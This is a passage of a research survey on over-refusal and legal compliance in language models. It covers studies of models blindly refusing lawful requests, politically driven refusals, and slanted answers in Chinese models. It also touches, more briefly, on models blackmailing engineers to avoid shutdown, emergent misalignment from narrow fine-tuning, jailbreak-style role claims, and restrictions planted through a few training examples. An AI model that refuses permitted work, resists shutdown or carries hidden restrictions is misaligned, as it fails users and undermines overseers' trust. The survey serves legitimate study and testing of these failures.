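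The matched examples also led to more missed refusals. Under reinforcement learning, the share of SorryBench requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. Some of the additional responses may have been harmless, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". They wouldn't have counted a response to the beer question that gave advice about peer pressure. Even so, a company that faces a penalty for each violation would have to read a sample of those responses before choosing the matched examples.

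Another comparison also suggests that the match itself matters. When the researchers used loosely rewritten versions of the matched examples for supervised fine-tuning, refusals in ordinary chat rose from 21.11% to between 54.56% and 60.34%. The share of SorryBench requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 7.95% to about 4%.

Each forbidden request and its rewritten version form a boundary pair, so a developer could use this method to produce pairs for Article 48 cheaply. However, whether GPT-4o answers a request is a poor test of whether the law allows the answer. Removing "without checking ID" from the beer question leaves "Which shops near me sell beer?", which GPT-4o would probably answer. That answer would still help a 16-year-old get alcohol. The lawful request should instead ask about phone chargers, or keep the beer and carry the "adult" marker. Somebody has to check every pair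 against the specification, or the training will reduce over-refusal by teaching the model to give forbidden answers.

The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows. They took several models without earlier instruction training and fine-tuned them on 256 forbidden requests and 1,024 general instructions, varying only the form of the refusals.

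Llama-3.1-8B trained on stock statements followed by explanations answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Removing the statements raised this to 71%, and it reached 80% in a version where each explanation named the specific action requested. Moving the statement after the explanation raised the figure from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim argue that attaching a stock sentence to hundreds of different requests encourages the model to rely on superficial cues, whereas an explanation, such as why counterfeiting money is illegal, depends on the request's meaning.

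Removing the statements barely changed how the models handled jailbreaks, but it did change how they responded to some plainly worded forbidden requests. In one collection of these requests, Mistral-7B complied with 0% after training with statements and explanations, 6% after training with explanations alone, and 8% when the explanations named the action.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning, but a developer could test the same idea with rewards. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards gave the highest rank to a refusal with a short apology and a statement of inability. The developer could instead award points for a reason specific to the request, such as "shops must check ID because they may not sell alcohol to minors", and see whether over-refusal falls.

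### Unjust rules

Standard tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous. Pattison and colleagues studied requests that do involve breaking a rule, but where the rule is unjust, absurd or open to an exception. Suppose a school bans all medicines from its classrooms and a 16-year-old asks how to keep her asthma inhaler with her anyway. Her use of the inhaler is lawful, so Article 48 doesn't forbid an answer, but a model trained to refuse questions about hiding drugs might well refuse this one.

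Pattison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help evading rules made by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and families. Most requests fell into one of four categories: the authority was illegitimate, the rule was bad, somebody applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The rest were controls with sound rules. Automatic checks removed cases where a moderate person could plausibly defend the rule, or where the method of evasion gave the model a separate reason to refuse.

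The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade defective rules and 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. But they failed to help with the other 75.4% of requests to evade defective rules, a pattern the researchers call blind refusal.

That figure includes responses that sympathised with the user or explained the legal ways to challenge the rule. A tenant who learned how to appeal against a landlord's rule, for example, would have received useful help, though not the help they asked for. Another check flagged 57.4% of the requests about defective rules as needing knowledge that is dangerous in its own right, such as knowledge about security systems. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests.

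In 56.5% of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often reason about a rule's legitimacy without acting on that reasoning. Models probably recognised the defect in fewer refusals than that, because a response counted as engaging with the defect even if it ended by defending the rule, and the GPT-5.4 judge marked responses as engaging more often than human reviewers did.

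Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade defective rules, while the GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8%. But Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the controls, so its greater willingness to help didn't mean it had better judgment.

### Refusals in criminal-law work

Lawyers and judges often work with material resembling what safety training teaches models to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to protect confidential files. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening sentence about the user's role. One version of that sentence identified the user as a defence lawyer, and another as legal counsel at a national supreme court.

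Both claims increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, and the increases were statistically significant. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim, and adding one changed that number little.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. Llama refused 18.8% of the English versions when the prompt stated no role and 69.0% when the prompt claimed to come from supreme court counsel. The effect depended on the language and model. Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing in any language.

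Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the models are already close to refusing these prompts and that the claim is enough to make them refuse, but they didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, safety training may have included jailbreaks in which users pretended to have a special role, which taught the models to refuse when they see such claims. But in Gemma and Apertus, an explicit jailbreak telling the model that its usual restrictions didn't apply caused fewer refusals than the polite legal claims did. If the models had simply learned to distrust jailbreaks, one would expect the explicit jailbreak to cause more refusals.

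For Article 48, the same problem could affect a teacher who mentions her job when asking for a lesson plan about the risks of drinking. A developer should test lawful requests with and without a stated role. The developer may decide that an unverified claim shouldn't make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but the claim shouldn't make the model less helpful either.

### What a model can verify or judge

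Developers have a serious reply to both studies, which is that a model can't check whether a user is a lawyer, or whether the landlord in a user's story really changed the lease retroactively. People who want help with something harmful would quickly learn which story to tell. Even if the story is true, a company might reasonably not want its model to decide which rules deserve obedience, because the same mistaken judgment could affect millions of users.

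The first part of this reply doesn't justify the refusals in the criminal-law study. The models didn't need to verify anything to summarise a published judgment, and they refused more often when they knew more about the legitimate purpose. The claim should make no difference when the answer would be harmless whoever received it.

The reply is stronger against *Blind Refusal*, because its cases describe facts that make the rule clearly unjust, and the models had only the user's account of those facts. Real users leave things out. But how much a model needs to verify a story depends on what would happen if the story were false. If the girl with the inhaler is lying, the result is only that a pupil has an inhaler at school, so a model can help her at little risk. It can still refuse to tell somebody with an equally sympathetic story how to disable an alarm.

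There is also a case for fixed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. But they acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when errors are severe or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A legal prohibition with a large penalty for each violation seems to fit that description.

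The specification should distinguish rules that bind the operator from rules that bind only the user, and give examples of both. A 17-year-old may reasonably argue that it is absurd for New York to let him drive but not buy beer. The model can discuss the argument, but it must not help him buy the beer, because Article 48 binds the operator regardless of the argument's merits. The school's medicine ban places no duty on the operator. Refusing the question about the inhaler wouldn't make the operator more compliant, so the model can weigh the girl's reasons.

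### Contrastive training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, try to prevent over-refusal before safety training starts. They explain how training on one request affects another by comparing gradients. If g(x) is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request x, then a small training step of size η on x changes the log-probability of refusing another request x′ by about

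η × g(x′) · g(x).

The dot product is large when the same weight changes would make both refusals more likely. Lu and colleagues used a version of this measure and found high similarity between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, which ordinary safety training did little to reduce. Training the model to refuse the harmful requests would therefore tend to make it refuse the lookalikes too. In one of their runs, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes temporarily reached about 10%.

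Their method adds a contrastive stage, in which the model learns to represent harmful requests and lookalikes differently. The researchers trained the model on 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes so that its activations in a middle layer were similar within each group and different between the groups. They kept the later layers fixed. They then fine-tuned the model in the usual way on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

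They compared this with the usual fine-tuning alone, and with a version that simply added the lookalikes to the fine-tuning data. The table gives the percentage of lawful requests each model answered in OR-Bench, a set of lookalikes not used in training, and the percentage of harmful requests it responded to safely.

| Model and measure | Usual fine-tuning | Lookalikes added to the data | Contrastive stage first |
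|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lawful requests answered | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safe responses | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lawful requests answered | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B, lawful requests answered | 59 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B, safe responses | 93 | 91 | 91 |

The contrastive stage greatly reduced over-refusal in all three models, with little or no loss of safety. It also reduced general ability somewhat. For example, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, though most other changes were smaller.

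Adding the lookalikes directly to the data worked less well, but this is weak evidence against boundary pairs. The lookalikes came from a different source than the harmful requests, so they weren't matched to them in the way Xue and colleagues recommend, and they made up only 250 of more than 21,000 examples. Even the usual fine-tuning led to far less over-refusal here than Xue and colleagues found with a similar mixture, so the amount of over-refusal depends heavily on the details of the training.

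For Article 48, the contrastive stage would have to separate requests by more than their wording. "How do I mix a margarita?" is lawful with an "adult" marker and forbidden with a "minor" one, so the two versions belong in opposite groups. Lu and colleagues didn't test this kind of condition. They also trained the refusals with supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning after the contrastive stage would preserve the separation or undo it.

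### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar study over-refusal by examining models' reasoning. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and found that the reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. They argue that a model should be able to reason about what a harmful answer would involve and still give a safe one, because this would help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

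SEAR uses two rewards on harmful requests. One increases, up to a limit, as the model explores harmful possibilities in its reasoning, and the other increases with the safety of its answer. On harmless requests, SEAR rewards the model for being helpful. It builds on TARS, a method that Kim and other researchers developed in 2025, which rewards safety only in the final answer.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole rollout. The model soon learned to give safe answers, so most of the remaining differences in reward came from the reasoning. Training therefore kept making the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers to them less helpful.

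They then tried to restore the balance by training only on rollouts whose answers weren't yet fully safe. This had the opposite effect, and the reasoning became less harmful over time. In the starting model, cautious reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together, so rewarding the whole rollout for a safe answer also reinforced the cautious reasoning before it.

Adding the reasoning and answer scores into one reward can penalize reasoning that the researchers wanted to encourage. Suppose the first rollout explores a harmful interpretation of the request and scores 0.3 for its reasoning, but its answer is only partly safe and scores 0.5. The second dismisses the request immediately, scoring 0 for its reasoning and 1 for its answer. The totals are 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.9, so every token in the first rollout, including the exploration, gets a negative advantage, and every token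 in the second gets a positive one.

SEAR instead calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. The first rollout's reasoning scores above the reasoning average of 0.15, so the update makes it more likely. Its answer scores below the answer average of 0.75, so it becomes less likely. The opposite happens to the second rollout. The model can then learn exploration from the first rollout and a safe answer from the second.

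The final model has 1.5 billion parameters and averages the weights of four training runs. Kim and Kumar combined its resistance to attacks (a) with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered (b), using the quadratic mean √((a² + b²)/2). SEAR scored 0.930. When they trained the same starting model on the same data with TARS's reward, it scored 0.892. Training with the sum of the two rewards gave a score of 0.910. The published TARS model, which has seven billion parameters, scored 0.909.

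The comparison with the rerun is the best evidence for the method, because the two runs differ only in the reward. However, the combined score favors unbalanced models. A model with perfect safety that answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, slightly more than one that achieves 90% on both. A company should look at the two rates separately.

SEAR also did slightly better when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one collection, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the rerun of TARS's reward and 0.894 for the summed reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and little came from separating the rewards.

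While considering the question about careless shops, a SEAR model might write out several ways for a minor to get beer before declining to help. If the service shows users the reasoning, a 16-year-old could read a forbidden answer there. An operator under Article 48 would also have to hide the reasoning or filter it as carefully as the answer.

### Whether narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

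Over-refusal affects requests that resemble the forbidden ones, but training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't disclose them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or deceptive answers about 20% of the time. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

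Those researchers showed that a few thousand narrow examples can have broad effects, and that these effects can depend on the apparent reason for the trained behaviour. However, they trained a harmful behaviour, so their result doesn't show that training a model to refuse would change its character.

Studies have found that training a model to refuse some requests can also make it refuse harmless ones or reduce its general ability. Xue and colleagues' supervised model refused school maths questions after refusal training on harmful requests. Son and colleagues taught models to refuse both unsafe questions and questions they couldn't answer. Training the safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability and the accuracy of their knowledge, while training them second preserved both. The effect may depend on what the model learned before and what it learns next, so a company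 that adds refusals for a new statute to an existing model should repeat its ordinary capability tests.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examines one possible cause of over-refusal in models trained on simple copying tasks. The researchers trained the models to refuse one task, then transferred internal activations from that task into runs of another to see which parts of the model caused refusal. Under a balanced training curriculum, over-refusal appeared to come from mechanisms that the two tasks shared. Under an unbalanced one, the model represented the tasks more separately. Real chatbots are far more complicated, but the result suggests that refusal might spread because the new training changes parts of the model that other tasks also use.

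Anthropic worries that a narrow rule could change the model's general attitude towards its users. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. A model trained this way might learn to put "covering myself" ahead of what the user needs. It could then become defensive about other subjects, such as tax or medicine.

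The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and doesn't report an experiment that tests it. But the concern applies to legal compliance, since many legal duties look self-protective when followed mechanically. California's requirement that chatbots refer users to crisis services is close to Anthropic's example. A model that learns to give a hotline number to anyone who mentions sadness might satisfy a cautious lawyer without helping a user who wanted to talk about a pet that had died.

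### Giving reasons for a rule

Anthropic's remedy is to explain the rules it wants its models to follow. *Claude's new constitution* argues that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour, and it tries to explain those too in the full constitution.

Some evidence suggests that reasons affect how training generalises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier research in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, a scaled-down version of the company's usual alignment training reduced such behaviour only slightly in a smaller model. The company also experimented with examples of Claude resisting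 similar temptations, and concluded that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions.

That work concerns blackmail and similar behaviour, so it only indirectly supports explaining a legal restriction. Kim and Kim's result is more directly relevant. They found that explanations led to less over-refusal than stock statements, but they didn't examine whether the models had become more self-protective elsewhere.

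A developer could test Anthropic's conjecture with Article 48 by training three copies of the same model on the same requests, with equally firm refusals. The first copy would be trained to refuse without giving a reason, the second to explain that alcohol is riskier for teenagers and that shops check ID to protect them, and the third to explain that the company could be fined. The developer would then ask all three about unrelated subjects, such as a rash or a dispute with a landlord. Graders who don't know which copy wrote each answer would count unnecessary warnings and referrals. If the third copy hedged more than the second, the reason given for the rule would have changed the model's behaviour on subjects the rule doesn't cover.

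## How compliance is tested, and what audits of Chinese models found

China has published pass marks for missed refusals and over-refusals, while the American and European laws described so far set none. Researchers have also audited how Chinese models respond to political requests. A developer preparing for Article 48 can borrow from the published tests and the audits, though the tests have gaps and the audits are easy to misread.

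### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises their requirements. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

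TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes how to carry out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). This document was developed into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents give the same figures in the English translations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

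| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions to refuse must cover 17 types of risk, including subversion, separatism and several kinds of discrimination. The questions to answer must cover sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A model that refused everything about Chinese politics should therefore fail the last test. For Article 48, the question about careless shops would belong with the questions to refuse, and the question about the friend who won't wake up with the questions to answer.

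TC260 made the refusal quotas requirements of the assessment, but the newer national standard moves the 95% and 5% figures to an appendix headed "for Reference". Its main text keeps the 90% mark and requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce illegal content, and to answer all others. In its introduction, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

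Both documents name reinforcement learning as a way to correct safety problems that a provider finds after launch, so they are more specific about training than the EU's recitals. They also define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% test therefore appears to measure the model without its output filter.

A company could pass these tests with a model that often breaks the rules. Under TC260-003, the company may write the questions and run the assessment itself. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then testing it again, but doesn't clearly require new questions for the final test. A model that has memorised 500 refusals could score 100% and still answer a forbidden question it hasn't seen. Both documents call for monthly updates to the questions the model should refuse, which would help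 if the company tested the model on the new questions before training on them.

The average can also hide complete failure on one type of risk. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on that risk, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass.

A sample of 300 is also small. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions would fail to refuse 21 of them on average, but it still has about a 10% chance of staying within the limit of 15 and passing. If the company can draw another sample after a failure, its chances improve.

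### Refusals and false answers on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu cite a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, as reporting that Chinese regulators focus heavily on politically sensitive questions when they audit models. The two researchers also asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government has censored, along with some less sensitive ones.

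When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of them, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. The other models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Differences in training data could explain part of this gap, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese websites. If they explained all of it, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. General caution or weaker technology can't fully explain the gap either, because the groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive topics.

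ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least. This fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic project, which may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Two of the Chinese models were no worse than the non-Chinese ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A test that counts only refusals would record this as an ordinary answer.

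The restrictions also affected harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Requests that differ only in the place

Different models refuse for many reasons, so a stronger test changes one fact in a request and checks whether the same model's response changes. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ten models: four from Chinese companies, four from American companies, and two smaller models with public weights, one from each country.

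The audit used 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, covering 18 topics. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but redirected the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of models explicitly refused.

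| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| US-developed | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Smaller models with public weights | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The Chinese-developed models treated foreign and fictional places about equally, so their high refusal rate for China wasn't a general reaction to place names. The US-developed models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the effect was much smaller.

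The researchers also varied whether a request involved organising other people. The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests that did and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, they refused 53.7% of those that involved organising and 23.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, where censors were more concerned with posts that could bring people together than with criticism.

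But the models also refused about 42% of anti-government requests that involved no organising, averaged over the three settings. To check whether the models had mistaken these requests for organising, Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three completed the task, and together they correctly classified 95.2% of the political criticism as not involving organising. The fourth, Doubao, refused 62 of its 432 classification requests.

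These models could evidently make a distinction that they often didn't apply when refusing requests. The comparison isn't exact, because the 42% comes from English requests to all four models, while the classification was in Chinese. Recognising that a request involves no organising also differs from judging it lawful.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect, raising refusals by 29.2 percentage points compared with 27.1 in English. The effect of naming China fell from about 62 points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often. That is, they avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to an official channel. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries,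 but the gap remained smaller than in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary.

### Why the audits don't identify the cause

The experiment with places shows that the models respond to the mention of China, but not why. They could have acquired this behaviour from the original training text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or some combination. Training to comply with Chinese law may well have contributed to the refusals, but these figures don't establish that it did. Filters may also have contributed, because Liu and colleagues counted a block by the company's platform as a refusal.

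The same paper also tested whether the gap between Chinese- and US-developed models was specific to politics, using 58 harmful political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this difference isn't statistically significant. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about 24% produced a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Removing GPT-4o and Gemini from the US group changed the difference to −0.9 points.

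The audits also don't measure how well the models comply with the Interim Measures. If all the requests about China in the experiment with places were permitted, the 86.1% refusal rate would be far above the 5% limit, and if all of them were forbidden, it would fall short of the required 95%. The researchers describe the activities as lawful, but they didn't have Chinese lawyers decide whether a chatbot may help with each one, so it is unclear which requests the models should have refused under Chinese law.

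### Restrictions in distilled models

A company that trains a small model to imitate a larger one may also copy its restrictions. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied this using R1, a reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek published. They collected 10,030 English prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 wouldn't answer properly but that three other models didn't flag as unsafe. R1 still failed to answer them properly when people ran it privately, so the restriction was at least partly in the weights.

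Only 2.7% of R1's restricted responses to these prompts were explicit refusals. The rest were stock answers favourable to China that didn't properly address the question. An auditor who searched for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all the restricted responses.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples connected with R1. These models gave restricted responses to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts. The restrictions had almost disappeared, probably because the training examples contained few or no restricted responses. Naseh and colleagues think a few may have been included by accident, since most of the restricted responses that remained concerned Tiananmen Square.

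They then added such responses deliberately, fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's responses about Taiwan. They tested it on 200 other prompts about Taiwan. With 30 added responses, the model gave restricted answers to 191 prompts (95.5%). Its scores on mathematics and science tests were largely unaffected, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

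Adding ten of R1's usual stock answers led to restricted responses on 82% of the Taiwan prompts. Replacing the text of those answers with one fixed refusal raised the figure to 98.5%, probably because a single repeated sentence was easier to learn. Adding more examples about Taiwan also made the model restrict its answers on other sensitive Chinese topics and skip its written reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

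This training shows that a restriction can pass from one model to another through a few dozen examples, and that it can be lost when those examples are missing. Because the training was supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't show how reinforcement learning spreads a restriction. A developer that trains a large model to comply with Article 48 and then distils a smaller one has to test both, because the smaller one may not refuse the question about careless shops.

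The reverse problem arises when a start-up builds on a model from a country with different rules. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that products built on DeepSeek's published weights can inherit its restrictions without their users knowing. For example, a homework assistant for New York teenagers built on those weights might comply fully with Article 48 and still give stock answers about Taiwan.

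### Designing a test for Article 48

Boundary pairs can be used for testing as well as training. Following Liu and colleagues, a developer could keep a request such as the margarita question fixed and change only the age marker. Lawyers should decide the correct response to each version before anyone sees the model's answers, and record any cases where they disagree.

A pair should count as correct only if the model handles both requests correctly. A model that refuses everything then scores zero, and one that refuses half of all requests at random gets about 25% of the pairs right. The developer should still report missed refusals and over-refusals separately.

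The test pairs must also be new to the model. If the training set contains the question "Which shops near me sell beer without checking ID?" and the test set has one about shops that "never card people", a good result mostly shows that the model recognises a paraphrase. Keeping whole situations out of the training set, such as every question about deliveries, would be safer. Once the developer has used a test question to improve the model, that question belongs in the training set and needs a replacement in the test set.

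The audits show no simple pattern in which language does worst. R1 gave restricted responses to 99.57% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and 15 of them were inconsistent between the two. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. The test was very small, and Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, did most of the scoring. Even so, both results support testing each language separately.

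**Deflection and false answers.** A deflection should be graded differently for each prompt in a pair. If a 16-year-old asks which shops are careless about checking ages and the chatbot changes the subject, it hasn't broken Article 48. If she asks about her unconscious friend and it suggests talking to a trusted adult sometime, it hasn't refused, but it has failed to help her. As with the party plan, the grader should therefore check separately for forbidden content and for the lawful help the user needed. It should also check the facts, because a wrong answer about alcohol poisoning could do more harm than a refusal.

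Low refusal rates can be especially misleading after a developer has changed how its model handles sensitive subjects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that control within the Qwen family had moved from refusals to slanted answers. Newer Qwen models refused none of the paper's sensitive prompts about China, but answered in language strongly slanted towards the government's position.

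**Weights and filters.** *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app adds filters to a model that already has trained restrictions. When a service's weights are private, outsiders usually can't tell whether a restriction comes from the model or the filters. The developer can find out by running each test on the model alone and then on the complete service.

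Suppose the model alone answers 40 of 1,000 forbidden requests and refuses 20 of 1,000 paired lawful requests. With the filters on, users receive 4 forbidden answers and 60 refusals or blocks of lawful requests. The filters stopped 36 forbidden answers but also blocked 40 lawful requests that the model would have answered. More refusal training would do little to reduce those blocks. If the developer publishes the weights, people who download the model can leave out the filters, so the relevant number of forbidden answers is 40 instead of 4.

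**Repeated tests.** A hosted model can change without an announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked OpenAI and DeepSeek models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time overall, but refusals on particular subjects changed. GPT-4.1 refused much more text related to Israel from August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication that September. An operator that uses another company's model should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule, as well as after its own changes.

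### What a test without violations can prove

Suppose a developer sends the chatbot 3,000 forbidden requests from minors and it handles every one correctly. If the true rate of violations is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a test of n requests finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is approximately 3/n. For 3,000 requests, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

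| Forbidden requests tested, with no violation | 95% upper bound | Violations at that rate in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer still can't rule out 1,000 violations in a million forbidden requests, though the true rate may be much lower. At Article 48's maximum of $25,000 per violation, those 1,000 violations would cost $25 million if a court counted every forbidden answer separately. To support a target of one violation in 10,000 requests, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

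A company could meet a 95% pass mark like China's and still face ruinous penalties under a law that punishes each violation. A model that refused exactly 95% of a million forbidden requests could give 50,000 forbidden answers, with a maximum penalty of $1.25 billion.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but the ten answers to one question will tend to succeed or fail together. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of trials is roughly

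n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Paraphrases of the same question create a similar problem. Testing more situations is therefore usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

Grading errors weaken the result too. If the grader misses one violation in ten, finding no violations in 3,000 answers supports an upper bound of about 0.11% on the violation rate. If it misses a whole type of violation, such as hints at the end of a refusal, the test gives no useful bound for that type, however many requests the developer adds.

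The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a bound calculated from blunt questions in English doesn't apply to long conversations in Spanish. The developer should calculate a separate bound for each important group of requests, which requires a large sample from each group.

A single failure raises the bound but doesn't invalidate the test. One violation in 3,000 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.16%. If the developer then fixes that case and reruns the same 3,000 questions without a violation, it still can't claim a bound of 0.1%, because the questions are no longer new to the developer or perhaps to the model.

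### Why most refusals may fall on lawful requests

A model can have low error rates on both banks and still be wrong in most of its refusals, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden, and a model refuses 95% of forbidden requests and 5% of lawful ones. In a million requests, it would refuse 950 forbidden requests and 49,950 lawful ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be wrong.

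| Kind of request | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 1,000 | 950 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Of the 50,900 refusals, 49,950 (about 98%) would be of lawful requests. For at least half of the refusals to be correct, the model would have to refuse no more than about one in 1,050 lawful requests.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for Chinese services, because the quotas apply to test banks, whose permitted questions are unusually sensitive. Most ordinary requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, look nothing like forbidden ones. Suppose instead that only 2% of the million requests are lawful but sensitive, and that the model refuses 5% of those and no other lawful requests. It would then refuse 1,000 lawful requests and 950 forbidden ones, so about 51% of its refusals would be mistakes. The share depends heavily on the traffic, so an operator should measure it on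 its own service.

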